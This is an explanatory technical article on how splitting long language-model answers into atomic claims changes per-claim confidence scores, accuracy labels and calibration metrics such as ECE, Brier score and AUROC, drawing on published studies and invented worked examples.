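# How Splitting Text into Atomic Claims Distorts Per-Claim Confidence Estimates

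## From a long answer to per-claim confidence and accuracy

Large language models often answer a question with several paragraphs that mix true and false statements. Researchers who want to know which parts to trust split the answer into atomic claims, short statements meant to carry one piece of information each. Each claim gets a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely it is to be true, and a verifier (a person or another model) checks the claim against evidence. The scores are well calibrated if they match the fraction of claims that the verifier finds true. For example, 80% of the claims scored 0.8 should be true.

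A second language model, following a prompt, usually splits the answer into claims. This step, called decomposition, involves choices about how much each claim contains, how much context it keeps, whether to keep words like "reportedly", and which statements count as claims. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, call it "typically ambiguous and highly sensitive to modeling choices". Different choices can change the confidence scores, the share of claims that pass the check, or both, so the same answer can look well or badly calibrated depending on the split.

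### Why one score per answer is too coarse

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which parts are wrong, and errors often share a sentence with correct information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies of real people, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A whole biography contained about 35 pieces. With a score of 0.6 for the whole text, a reader could not tell which 14 of the 35 to doubt.

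A single score can also hide bad confidence estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an answer contains two claims, and the model gives 0.9 to the false one and 0.1 to the true one. The average confidence is 0.5, which exactly matches the share of true claims, even though the individual scores are almost as wrong as they could be. This matters wherever people act on the claims separately. Amit and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that lists several possible conditions, where a clinician needs a usable confidence for each condition to decide what to test for first.

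### The steps of the pipeline

The following answer is invented, as are the chemist and the medal. Later sections return to it.

> Lena Varga was a Hungarian chemist. She reportedly won the Brandt Medal in 1962 for her early work on catalysts.

One reasonable decomposition stays close to the sentences:

1. Lena Varga was a Hungarian chemist.
2. Lena Varga reportedly won the Brandt Medal in 1962 for her early work on catalysts.

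Another cuts finer:

1. Lena Varga was Hungarian.
2. Lena Varga was a chemist.
3. Lena Varga won the Brandt Medal.
4. Lena Varga won the Brandt Medal in 1962.
5. Lena Varga won the Brandt Medal for her early work on catalysts.

The finer list drops "reportedly" and states the award three times. If only the year is wrong, a verifier could pass one of the two coarse claims but four of the five fine ones. The next section explains this effect of claim size.

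Between the raw answer and a calibration figure, a typical study goes through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The model answers a prompt at length | Supplies the text under study |
| Decompose | The decomposer turns the text into claims | Wording and set of claims |
| Decontextualize | A model rewrites each claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone ("She" becomes "Lena Varga") | Wording |
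| Filter | A rule or a model discards claims that are off topic or impossible to check | Set of claims |
| Score confidence | A confidence measure gives each claim a number from 0 to 1 | Produces the confidence scores |
| Label | The verifier compares each claim with evidence | Produces the measured accuracy |
| Compare | The researcher sets scores against labels | Produces the calibration figures |

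The steps do not always follow the order shown in the table. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to select a verifiable sentence, then decontextualize it, and then decompose it. The procedure may stop early with the result "No verifiable claim" or "Cannot be decontextualized". Decontextualization, which ought to affect only a sentence's wording, can therefore remove the sentence from the evaluation.

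Claims are filtered for different reasons. In *ContextClaim*, Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) explain that automated fact-checking usually begins by deciding which claims are worth checking, because retrieving evidence and verifying claims takes substantial resources. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) kept only objective claims for their claim-level evaluation, because nobody can definitively verify subjective ones. Under either policy, measured accuracy describes only the claims that were kept, not the whole answer.

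The scoring and labelling steps do not change the claims, but most versions of both depend on how the claims are worded. The decomposer's choice of wording can therefore affect measured calibration by changing both the confidence score and the label.

### FActScore and its assumptions

The common form of this pipeline goes back to FActScore, which measures accuracy and leaves confidence out. Min and colleagues asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT broke each sentence into draft facts, and human annotators revised them. A second group of annotators then labelled every fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. For an answer $y$ with the list of facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of supported facts:

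$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact is equally important, and pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions, and they warn against using the score on nuanced or open-ended material. The first assumption does not fully hold even for biographies. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system, and about 70% of their disagreements concerned facts whose support was debatable.

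The prompt's request for "independent facts" adds a further assumption, that each fact can stand and be checked independently. The prompt's demonstrations violate this assumption. For example, one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields, among others, the facts that he became an astronaut, that he became one of the third group of astronauts, and that NASA selected him for that group in 1963. If the first is false, so are the others. When facts are weighted equally, a single event therefore counts several times.

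Annotators split InstructGPT's facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so on balance they wanted larger units than the model produced. Min and colleagues still judged the model's facts close enough to the human ones to use them without revision in the automated version of the score, which made the method cheap to apply.

Filtering out facts labeled "irrelevant" can change a model's score considerably. The label typically marks a fact that depends on an earlier, unsupported one. For example, if an actor never appeared in a show, the fact that the show was on television doesn't belong in the actor's biography. The published scores can be reproduced only by keeping irrelevant facts in the denominator. By a rough calculation from the published label shares, removing them would raise ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65% and PerplexityAI's from 72% to about 85%, even though their answers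 would be unchanged.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) still follows the same sequence of decomposition, evidence retrieval and verification, and notes that implementations differ in how they define atomicity and in whether they add filters. Replacing the components can change the scores substantially. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the method with openly available models and applied it to the biographies that Min and colleagues had published. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% under one of the original automated setups to 50.1%, and ChatGPT's from 71.6% to 46.5%, while the ranking of the ten models stayed the same. The rebuild changed both the decomposer and the verifier, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. It matters little for ranking models but a great deal for calibration, because an average confidence of 0.7 would look accurate under the first setup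 and badly inflated under the second.

### Where the confidence scores come from

Accuracy is half of the comparison. For the other half, researchers use five main kinds of confidence measure.

The first method measures agreement with resampled answers. The researcher gives the model the original prompt another $K$ times, say 20, and counts the new answers that support the claim, $K_s$. The confidence is $K_s/K$. A variant leaves out answers that don't mention the matter and divides the number of supporting answers by the number that either support or contradict the claim.

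A more direct approach is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure called P(True), which is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" in response. Later researchers applied the method to atomic claims.

The model can also state its confidence as a number, for instance when prompted to rate a claim from 0 to 10. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims with a confidence score beside each, such as 0.3 for a date it could not confirm, before writing the final answer.

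A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each as it writes. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) traced each extracted claim back to a passage of the original text and took the geometric mean of the passage's token probabilities, which is the $L$-th root of the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens.

Finally, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wrote questions from each claim, had the model answer each question several times, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. They found that regenerating a biography's sentences would not work, because one attempt might describe the person's family next and another their profession. This variation looks like uncertainty about the facts when only their order is uncertain.

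These measures respond differently to how a claim is worded, as a later section explains. Token probabilities differ somewhat from the others because they come from the original passage rather than the wording of the extracted claim.

### What calibration means for claims, and how to measure it

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives the formal definition. Let an answer consist of the claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$, let $y_i$ be 1 if claim $c_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $f(c_i)$ be its confidence score. In slightly simplified notation, a model has atomic calibration if

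$$P\big(y_i = 1 \mid f(c_i) = \beta\big) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \in [0,1].$$

Response-level calibration, which the paper calls macro calibration, applies the same condition to whole answers, replacing the individual label with the share of true claims, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$.

The definition treats the list of claims as given. For Lena Varga there are at least two lists, one with $N = 2$ and one with $N = 5$, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. So whether a model "is calibrated at the atomic level" also depends on the decomposer, the confidence measure and the verifier.

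No finite set of claims can test the condition at every possible value of $\beta$. Researchers therefore sort claims into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j) - \mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of claims, $|B_j|$ the number in bin $j$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_j)$ the share of them that are true and $\mathrm{conf}(B_j)$ their mean confidence. Lower is better. Take ten invented claims, four with a confidence of 0.4 and six with 0.8, and two bins:

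| Bin | Claims | Mean confidence | True claims | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| above 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.15 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.24$. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of claims in each bin, which depend on how many claims the decomposer produces. Studies also define the bins differently. Liu, Khalifa and Wang used ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE values from different papers are not strictly comparable.

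The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and label:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(c_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

For the ten claims it comes to 0.288. That is worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 0.5 every time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means the scores separate true from false claims perfectly, and 0.5 means they rank them no better than chance. The example has four true and six false claims, which make 24 true-false pairs. The true claim scores higher in 9 pairs, ties in 12 and scores lower in 3, so the AUROC is $(9 + 6)/24 = 0.625$.

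As Kadavath and colleagues point out, AUROC does not measure calibration. If every 0.8 in the example became 0.5 and every 0.4 became 0.25, the ECE would drop to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but the AUROC would stay at 0.625 because the order of the claims is unchanged. The measures can also move in different directions in real experiments. On biographies, Liu and Wang's training method raised the share of true claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. On FactBench, another test set of long answers, ECE and AUROC both improved.

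The choice of which claims to compare also matters. Amit and colleagues distinguish between an AUROC that pools claims from all answers and one that compares claims only within the same answer. A model can do well on the pooled version merely by giving higher scores to everything it writes about easy topics, even if its scores don't help the reader identify which sentence of a particular answer to doubt.

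### A reference study

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also reports the most systematic experiments with these definitions. It tests seven open models, with two sizes of Llama 3 Instruct, two of Mistral Instruct and three of Qwen2 Instruct. The questions come from three datasets. Bios asks for biographies of 500 people, LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu has 7,917 entities that came up in real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o split every answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The study compared five confidence measures: the two versions of resampling (each with 20 new answers), P(True) with and without the topic shown, and a stated rating from 0 to 10.

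With the decomposer and verifier fixed, ECE varied widely with the choice of confidence measure. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Bios, it was 0.100 when confidence was the share of supporting answers, 0.268 for the stated rating, and 0.374 for the resampling variant that excludes answers that don't address the claim. In most comparisons, ECE was higher for claims than for whole answers. For the smaller Mistral model on Bios, using P(True) with the topic provided, ECE was 0.083 for whole answers and 0.248 for claims. The kind of cancellation shown in the two-claim example above would produce such a gap.

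The reliability of the claim-level figures depends on the claim lists and labels behind them, and there is little evidence of how accurate those are. The researchers compared GPT-4o's work with their own manual segmentation on 30 hand-picked samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, counting missing claims, excessive splitting and wrong labels together. They also cite FActScore's 2% error rate, but that is the difference between a human and an automated score for a whole system. Wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out in that difference, whereas ECE and AUROC depend on each individual label.

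Faulty splitting is probably not the only reason confidence estimates are poor at fine resolution. Amit and colleagues built tasks in which the units are fixed in advance and the correct output is known exactly, such as the individual entries of a matrix product. Across more than 50 models, confidence scores largely failed to separate correct from incorrect entries, even where they still worked for larger units such as whole rows. Matrix entries need no decomposer or rewriting, so small units can be hard to rank even when their boundaries are clear. The experiment doesn't measure how much additional error comes from splitting ordinary prose, where the boundaries are a matter of choice.

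## How large each claim is

The decomposer has to choose where to divide ordinary prose into claims, and the most basic choice is how much information each claim contains. The more information a claim contains, the less likely it is to be entirely true. If the confidence scores do not fall by the same amount, a model that looks well calibrated on short claims will look overconfident on long ones, even though the text is the same.

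### The arithmetic of merged claims

Suppose a sentence makes $k$ separate statements, and the verifier accepts it only if all of them are true. Let $p_i$ be the probability that statement $i$ is true. If the statements are independent, the probability that the whole sentence is true is the product of the $p_i$. For five statements that are each 90% likely, this probability is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

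Statements about the same person or event are rarely independent, but the individual probabilities still limit the answer:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If each of a sentence's five statements is true in 90% of cases, the accuracy of the whole sentence can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.5 when errors never coincide, because each statement is then false in a different 10% of cases, and 0.9 when all five are false in the same 10%.

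| Statements in the unit, each 90% likely | Errors never coincide | Independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

If the five statements are independent, a confidence measure that gives 0.9 to each of them and to the sentence that contains them has an ECE of zero for claims and 0.31 for sentences. A measure that is too cautious and gives 0.6 to everything has an ECE of 0.30 for claims and only 0.01 for sentences. Coarser units can therefore make calibration look better or worse. They lower the accuracy that the scores have to match, which hurts scores that were about right or too high and helps scores that were too low.

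Whether the scores also fall depends on how the researcher obtains them. When confidence is the share of resampled answers that support a unit, an answer supports a merged sentence only if it supports every part, so the sentence cannot score higher than its least supported part. Ratings stated by the model have no such limit. A model that rates five short claims at 0.9 each may well give 0.9 again when given the full sentence.

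### The same answers scored as sentences and as claims

Bouchard and colleagues tested this by giving two sets of questions to five models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick). One set consists of requests for biographies of 500 people. They built the other themselves, with 100 questions each about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains, choosing the entries in each category with the longest Wikipedia articles. Each model wrote one answer to each question for evaluation and ten more for resampling.

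The text-processing library spaCy split every answer into sentences, and Gemini-2.5-Flash split the same answer into claims. Biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.4 sentences and 21.8 claims. Gemini-2.5-Flash then graded each sentence and each claim against the Wikipedia article. The grading prompt required a "No" for any that contained information missing from the article, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail a sentence.

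The table gives the results for biographies. For "stated" confidence, the model chose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". For "entailment", a small language-inference model estimated how likely each resampled answer was to imply the unit, and the score is the average estimate.

| Model | Accuracy: claims | Accuracy: sentences | ECE, stated: claims | ECE, stated: sentences | ECE, entailment: claims | ECE, entailment: sentences |
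|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.723 | 0.462 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.733 | 0.455 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.347 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.532 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.686 | 0.411 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Every model's accuracy is 0.26 to 0.30 lower when the unit is a sentence rather than a claim. Averaged over the five models, accuracy falls by 0.275 and the ECE of stated confidence rises by 0.238. On the science and geography questions, accuracy falls by 0.189 and ECE rises by 0.204. This is roughly what would happen if the models stated about the same confidence for a sentence as for a claim, and that confidence was already too high. For Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies, the Brier score of stated confidence rises from 0.22 to 0.44, far worse than the 0.25 from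 answering 0.5 every time.

The ECE of entailment hardly changes, going from 0.10–0.15 for claims to 0.13–0.17 for sentences on biographies, and from 0.14–0.17 to 0.15–0.22 on the other questions. Resampling alone does not explain this stability, because a related measure uses the same resampled answers and is not stable. It checks only whether the answers avoid contradicting the unit. On biographies, its ECE rises from 0.16–0.27 for claims to 0.41–0.55 for sentences with four of the models, and falls from 0.61 to 0.42 with Llama-4. An answer that omits a date does not contradict it, so it counts in favour of a long sentence even if it covers only half of what the sentence says.

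There is also a measure that looks better calibrated when claims are merged into sentences. It turns each unit into a question and counts how often the model's repeated answers match exactly. Its ECE on biographies was 0.32–0.44 for claims and 0.09–0.20 for sentences. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the claim figure was 0.42, but only 27.7% of the claims were false, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.277. Many scores must therefore have been too low. Sentences were less accurate than claims, which brought accuracy closer to such low scores. The comparison is imperfect because Bouchard and colleagues asked two questions per sentence and one per claim, but it shows why a lower ECE at one unit size is weak evidence that a measure is good.

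Ranking also got worse with larger units. On biographies, the AUROC of entailment was 0.72–0.79 for claims and 0.65–0.72 for sentences. With the best measure for each model and unit size, AUROC was 0.73–0.80 for claims and 0.65–0.72 for sentences on biographies, and 0.67–0.72 for claims and 0.57–0.67 for sentences on the science and geography questions. Stated confidence had a lower AUROC for claims but dropped less, from 0.59–0.69 for claims to 0.56–0.67 for sentences on biographies.

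AUROC is probably lower for sentences than for single claims because a false sentence can be mostly true. A false sentence with five claims may contain four true ones, so resampled answers agree with most of it, and it looks much like a true sentence. A false claim scored alone has no true claims around it to raise that agreement. Lower accuracy at the sentence level does not by itself reduce AUROC, which compares true units with false ones regardless of how many there are of each. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is inherently harder at the sentence level. That is a fair description of the task, but the models' knowledge is the same in both cases.

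Part of the gap may also come from the grading, which is less reliable for long units. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini-2.5-Flash on 82–85% of sentences and 89–92% of claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also describes a verifier that accepts multi-part claims based on partial evidence.

### Testing the independence formula

For Llama-4 the published counts make it possible to compare the real loss of accuracy with the formula. Its biographies contained 7,972 objective claims and 2,701 sentences, or 2.95 claims per sentence. With a claim accuracy of 0.686, independence predicts a sentence accuracy of

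$$0.686^{2.95} \approx 0.33,$$

and the graded figure was 0.411. On the science and geography questions there were 9,842 objective claims in 2,226 sentences, or 4.42 per sentence. There the formula predicts $0.734^{4.42} \approx 0.25$, and the graded figure was 0.541, more than twice as high.

The natural explanation is that errors cluster. If a model invents a medal, the year and the reason for the award are also wrong, but the sentence fails only once. Variation in sentence length also raises the true average above the formula, even without clustering. If half of the sentences had one claim and half had five, the average would be three claims. Independent errors would then give a sentence accuracy of 0.42, while the formula gives 0.32 for three claims in every sentence. Uneven sentence length could therefore explain the whole gap on biographies. It is a less plausible explanation for the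 other questions, where even an equal mix of one-claim and eight-claim sentences would reach only 0.41, well short of 0.541.

The two lists also differ in content because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims from the claim list but kept every sentence, since a sentence usually mixes objective and subjective material. Judging by the average number of claims per answer, the filter removed about 26% of the claims in Llama-4's biographies and about 3% of those in its science and geography answers. A sentence like "She remains one of the most admired chemists of her generation" may add nothing to the claim list, but it stays in the sentence list and will probably fail when checked against Wikipedia. Some of the fall in accuracy from 0.686 to 0.411 therefore reflects this difference in content. With the subjective claims put back, there would be about 4.0 claims per sentence, and the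 formula would predict 0.22 if those claims were as accurate as the others, which would allow for more clustering. The science and geography answers give a better comparison because the filter removed so few of their claims, and their accuracy falls less, from 0.734 to 0.541.

### How much decomposers differ

Whole sentences are much larger than short claims, but most studies choose among decomposers that all aim for short claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of these decomposers. It ran six of them on the same biographies and used the same verifier for all six. The biographies, released by Min and colleagues, cover 500 people and come from 12 language models.

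DecompScore compares the quality of decompositions. A language model checks every extracted claim against the sentence it came from, and the score is the average number of claims per biography that pass. The model does not check claims against Wikipedia, so a false claim still counts if the source sentence supports it.

| Decomposer | Supported claims per biography (DecompScore) | Share of claims that the sentence supports | FActScore |
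|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 27.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| PredPatt, a rule-based extractor, with a model to smooth the wording | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore examples with an instruction to split as much as possible | 32.1 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Examples based on Russell and neo-Davidsonian semantics | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

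The WiCE prompt and the last decomposer yield the same FActScore, although one produces twice as many supported claims as the other. The arithmetic above, where smaller units were always at least as accurate, applies to one unit at a time. Across a whole text, splitting also gives long units more weight, because they become many claims while short ones stay as they are. Suppose a text has one short, true claim and one long claim with four parts, only one of which is true. Splitting the long claim lowers the accuracy from 1 out of 2 to 2 out of 5. If a model makes most of its mistakes in its most detailed sentences, finer splitting can therefore lower the measured accuracy.

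The size and direction of the change in score depended on which model wrote the text. GPT-4's score fell from 55.9% with the original FActScore prompt to 51.1% with the finest decomposer, while that of StableLM, a much weaker model, rose from 13.5% to 13.8%. GPT-4 ranked first with the FActScore prompt but third with PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and the largest Alpaca model. No source could confirm some of PredPatt's output, such as "Rights are civil", which it took from a mention of civil rights.

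Wanner and colleagues did not collect confidence scores. But a confidence measure that averaged 0.35 on these biographies would match the accuracy under the FActScore prompt and be 11 points too high under PredPatt, unless PredPatt's odd wording also lowered the confidence scores.

Their finest decomposer draws on two theories of what a smallest claim is. In Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, an atomic fact consists of one individual having a property or of several individuals standing in a relation. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that grew out of the philosopher Donald Davidson's work, adds that the event a verb describes is an individual too. The core of the sentence about Lena Varga's medal then has the form

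$$\exists e\,[\text{winning}(e) \wedge \text{by}(e, \text{Varga}) \wedge \text{of}(e, \text{Brandt Medal}) \wedge \text{in}(e, 1962)].$$

Each part between the $\wedge$ signs names one property or one relation between two things, which gives a principled place to stop splitting. Wanner and colleagues rewrote the 21 example decompositions from FActScore by hand to follow this rule and used them in the prompt. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction, because the two prompts that share FActScore's examples gave nearly the same results with different instructions.

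Splitting a sentence can also lose the link between its parts. In the formula, every part describes the same event $e$, but separate claims may describe different events. If Varga won the Brandt Medal in 1958 and some other prize in 1962, then "Varga won the Brandt Medal" and "Varga won a prize in 1962" are both true, but the original sentence is false. A sentence can therefore be wrong even when every claim taken from it is right, and its accuracy can fall below the lower limit given earlier.

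In practice, the decomposers split text less finely than the theory describes. For a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, none of them separated the day, month and year, and none produced the plain claim that he died. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) added a second round of decomposition because the first often left more than one claim in a unit. A list of "atomic" claims therefore usually contains claims of different sizes, and the accuracy of the larger ones follows the same arithmetic as the accuracy of sentences.

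Wanner and colleagues prefer the decomposer with the highest DecompScore, which counts supported claims, and they regard the FActScore it produces as the most reliable estimate of a text's accuracy. The count is a doubtful guide to reliability because it doesn't penalize repetition or unsupported claims. Adding "Lena Varga won a medal" to a list that already has "Lena Varga won the Brandt Medal" raises the score without adding information. PredPatt outscores the prompt with a grammatical parse, although 14% of PredPatt's claims lack support in the sentence, against about 6% for the parse prompt. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the best DecompScore for a given passage is hard to determine without reference decompositions, and they also read samples by hand. A further problem for calibration is that even a perfect decomposition at one size would give the accuracy only for claims of that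 size, while somebody who acts on whole sentences needs the accuracy of whole sentences.

### Why whole answers look better calibrated than claims

Bouchard and colleagues found worse calibration for sentences than for claims with most measures. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* usually found better calibration for whole answers, which are larger still, than for claims. The results are compatible because the two studies combine claims differently. Bouchard and colleagues label a sentence 0 if any part of it is wrong and 1 otherwise. *Atomic Calibration* averages over an answer's claims to get both its label and its confidence. Averaging does not lower accuracy the way an all-or-nothing label does, and it lets errors cancel, as in the earlier two-claim example.

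For an answer with $N$ claims, the gap between confidence and accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(c_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(c_i) - y_i\big).$$

Suppose every answer has ten claims. Five have a score of 1.0, and four of those are true. The other five have a score of 0.2, and two of those are true. The first group is overconfident by 0.2 and the second is underconfident by 0.2, so the claim-level ECE is 0.2. These errors cancel when averaged over the whole answer, which has an average confidence of 0.6 and six true claims out of ten, so the answer-level ECE is zero. If the second group had scores of 0.6 instead, both groups would be overconfident by 0.2, and the ECE would be 0.2 at both levels.

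The published figures for biographies include examples of each situation. For the smaller Mistral model, P(True) without the topic had an ECE of 0.302 for claims and 0.160 for answers. For the smallest Qwen2 model, the share of supporting resampled answers had an ECE of 0.109 for claims and 0.054 for answers. The smaller Mistral model's stated ratings barely improved, from 0.445 to 0.414, which suggests that nearly all of the error was in the same direction. In a few comparisons, ECE was higher for answers than for claims, as with the smallest Qwen2 model's stated ratings on WildHallu (0.091 versus 0.082). This can happen because pooling claims gives long answers more weight, whereas answer-level ECE counts every answer equally.

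The number of data points is unlikely to explain the pattern. The 500 biographies give 500 points at the answer level and many times more at the claim level. Small samples tend to inflate ECE, so having fewer points would make the answers look worse rather than better.

Brier scores are even harder to compare between claims and whole answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on biographies, with confidence measured by how many resampled answers support each claim, the Brier score was 0.178 for claims and 0.033 for answers. Much of that difference would exist even with perfect calibration. If every claim has a 70% chance of being true and a score of 0.7, calibration is perfect, but each label is 0 or 1, so the expected Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. In an answer with 30 such claims, the share that are true will be close to 0.7, and if the claims are independent, the expected Brier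 score for the answer is 0.007.

Confidence and calibration can also vary within an answer. *Atomic Calibration* divides the claims of each answer into five consecutive parts. Average confidence declined toward the end when measured with P(True) or stated ratings, but with resampling it was lowest in the middle, where biographies give details that other versions of the answer may leave out. Amit and colleagues found a stronger drift in their tasks, where the ECE of the raw token-probability score rose from roughly 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. Those tasks use fixed units, so changes in claim size cannot have caused the drift. In ordinary prose, later sentences may be longer or more detailed, so the effects of position and claim size would be hard to tell apart.

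### Choosing the size sentence by sentence

A decomposer can produce claims of different sizes within one text. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits only the sentences that seem to need it, mainly because splitting everything is slow. It generates five answers to each question and evaluates the first. A language-inference model compares each sentence of the first answer with the other four answers and estimates the probabilities that another answer supports the sentence (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The averages of these probabilities determine how *AGSC* handles the sentence.

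| Most likely relation | Difference between entailment and contradiction | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment or contradiction | Any | Score the sentence whole |
| Neutral | Above 0.1 | Split it into claims and average their scores |
| Neutral | 0.1 or less | Leave it out as irrelevant |

The second row is based on the idea that a sentence with a neutral verdict and some leaning may contain a mix of claims, such as a supported claim and one that the other answers never mention. Between 40% and 70% of sentences were judged neutral, and the rule split only about a quarter as many candidates as full decomposition would. Total running time fell by about 60%.

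Luo and colleagues judged AGSC by how strongly its uncertainty scores for whole answers correlated with FActScore. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, the correlation had a strength of 0.71. LUQ, an earlier method based on resampling, reached 0.57 when it split every sentence into claims and 0.55 when it split none. On biographies by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, LUQ did worse with claims (0.24) than with whole sentences (0.32), and AGSC reached 0.34. Splitting sentences into claims therefore does not reliably improve even the ranking of whole answers.

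The adaptive rule explains only part of AGSC's performance, since AGSC also groups sentences by topic and gives more weight to the main topics. On GPT-4.1-mini biographies, removing the adaptive rule reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.51, and removing the topic groups reduced it to 0.68. On LongFact, the topic groups mattered more than the rule. Removing them reduced the correlation from 0.37 to 0.20, and removing the rule reduced it to 0.29.

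Like AUROC, a correlation does not measure calibration, and mixing units of different sizes means that the same score can mean different things. A score of 0.6 for a whole sentence is the confidence that everything in it is true, while 0.6 for a split sentence is an average over its claims, some of which may be nearly certain and others doubtful. The rule also keeps sentences whole when the other answers clearly support them, so high scores will belong disproportionately to units with several claims, which have more ways to be wrong.

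Leaving sentences out is riskier because the omitted sentences may be invented. If a model invents an award in one answer and doesn't mention it in the others, the inference model may find neither support nor conflict, and the rule then drops the sentence as irrelevant. The entailment measure in the Bouchard experiment would have given that sentence a low score. Luo and colleagues warn that a weak inference model could cause their method to skip invented content, especially in medical or legal text. On their biographies, skipping sentences still worked better than giving them a neutral score of 0.5. The neutral score gave a correlation of 0.54.

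### The case for intermediate units

Bouchard and colleagues tested only sentences and atomic claims, but they suggest trying a size in between, modeled on the "factoid" of Farquhar and colleagues, which contains several atomic claims. One reason is that question-based confidence measures work poorly when a claim is too small to yield a question with a single right answer. The FActScore annotators also favored larger claims, merging the model's draft facts more often than they split them.

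The best size may also depend on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) varied "atomicity", a measure of how much information a claim contains, and recorded how confident different verifiers were in their verdicts. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 verifier was most confident on very small claims (atomicity 0), while a fine-tuned T5 model was most confident on larger ones (atomicity 2). Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the verdicts were more accurate.

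Calibration would still depend on claim size if the text were split into claims of intermediate size. Two independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true have an 81% chance of both being true, so a measure calibrated on the single claims would be nine points too high on the pair unless its score fell to match. Larger units keep related details together and reduce the number of times one mistake is counted, but they make errors harder to locate.

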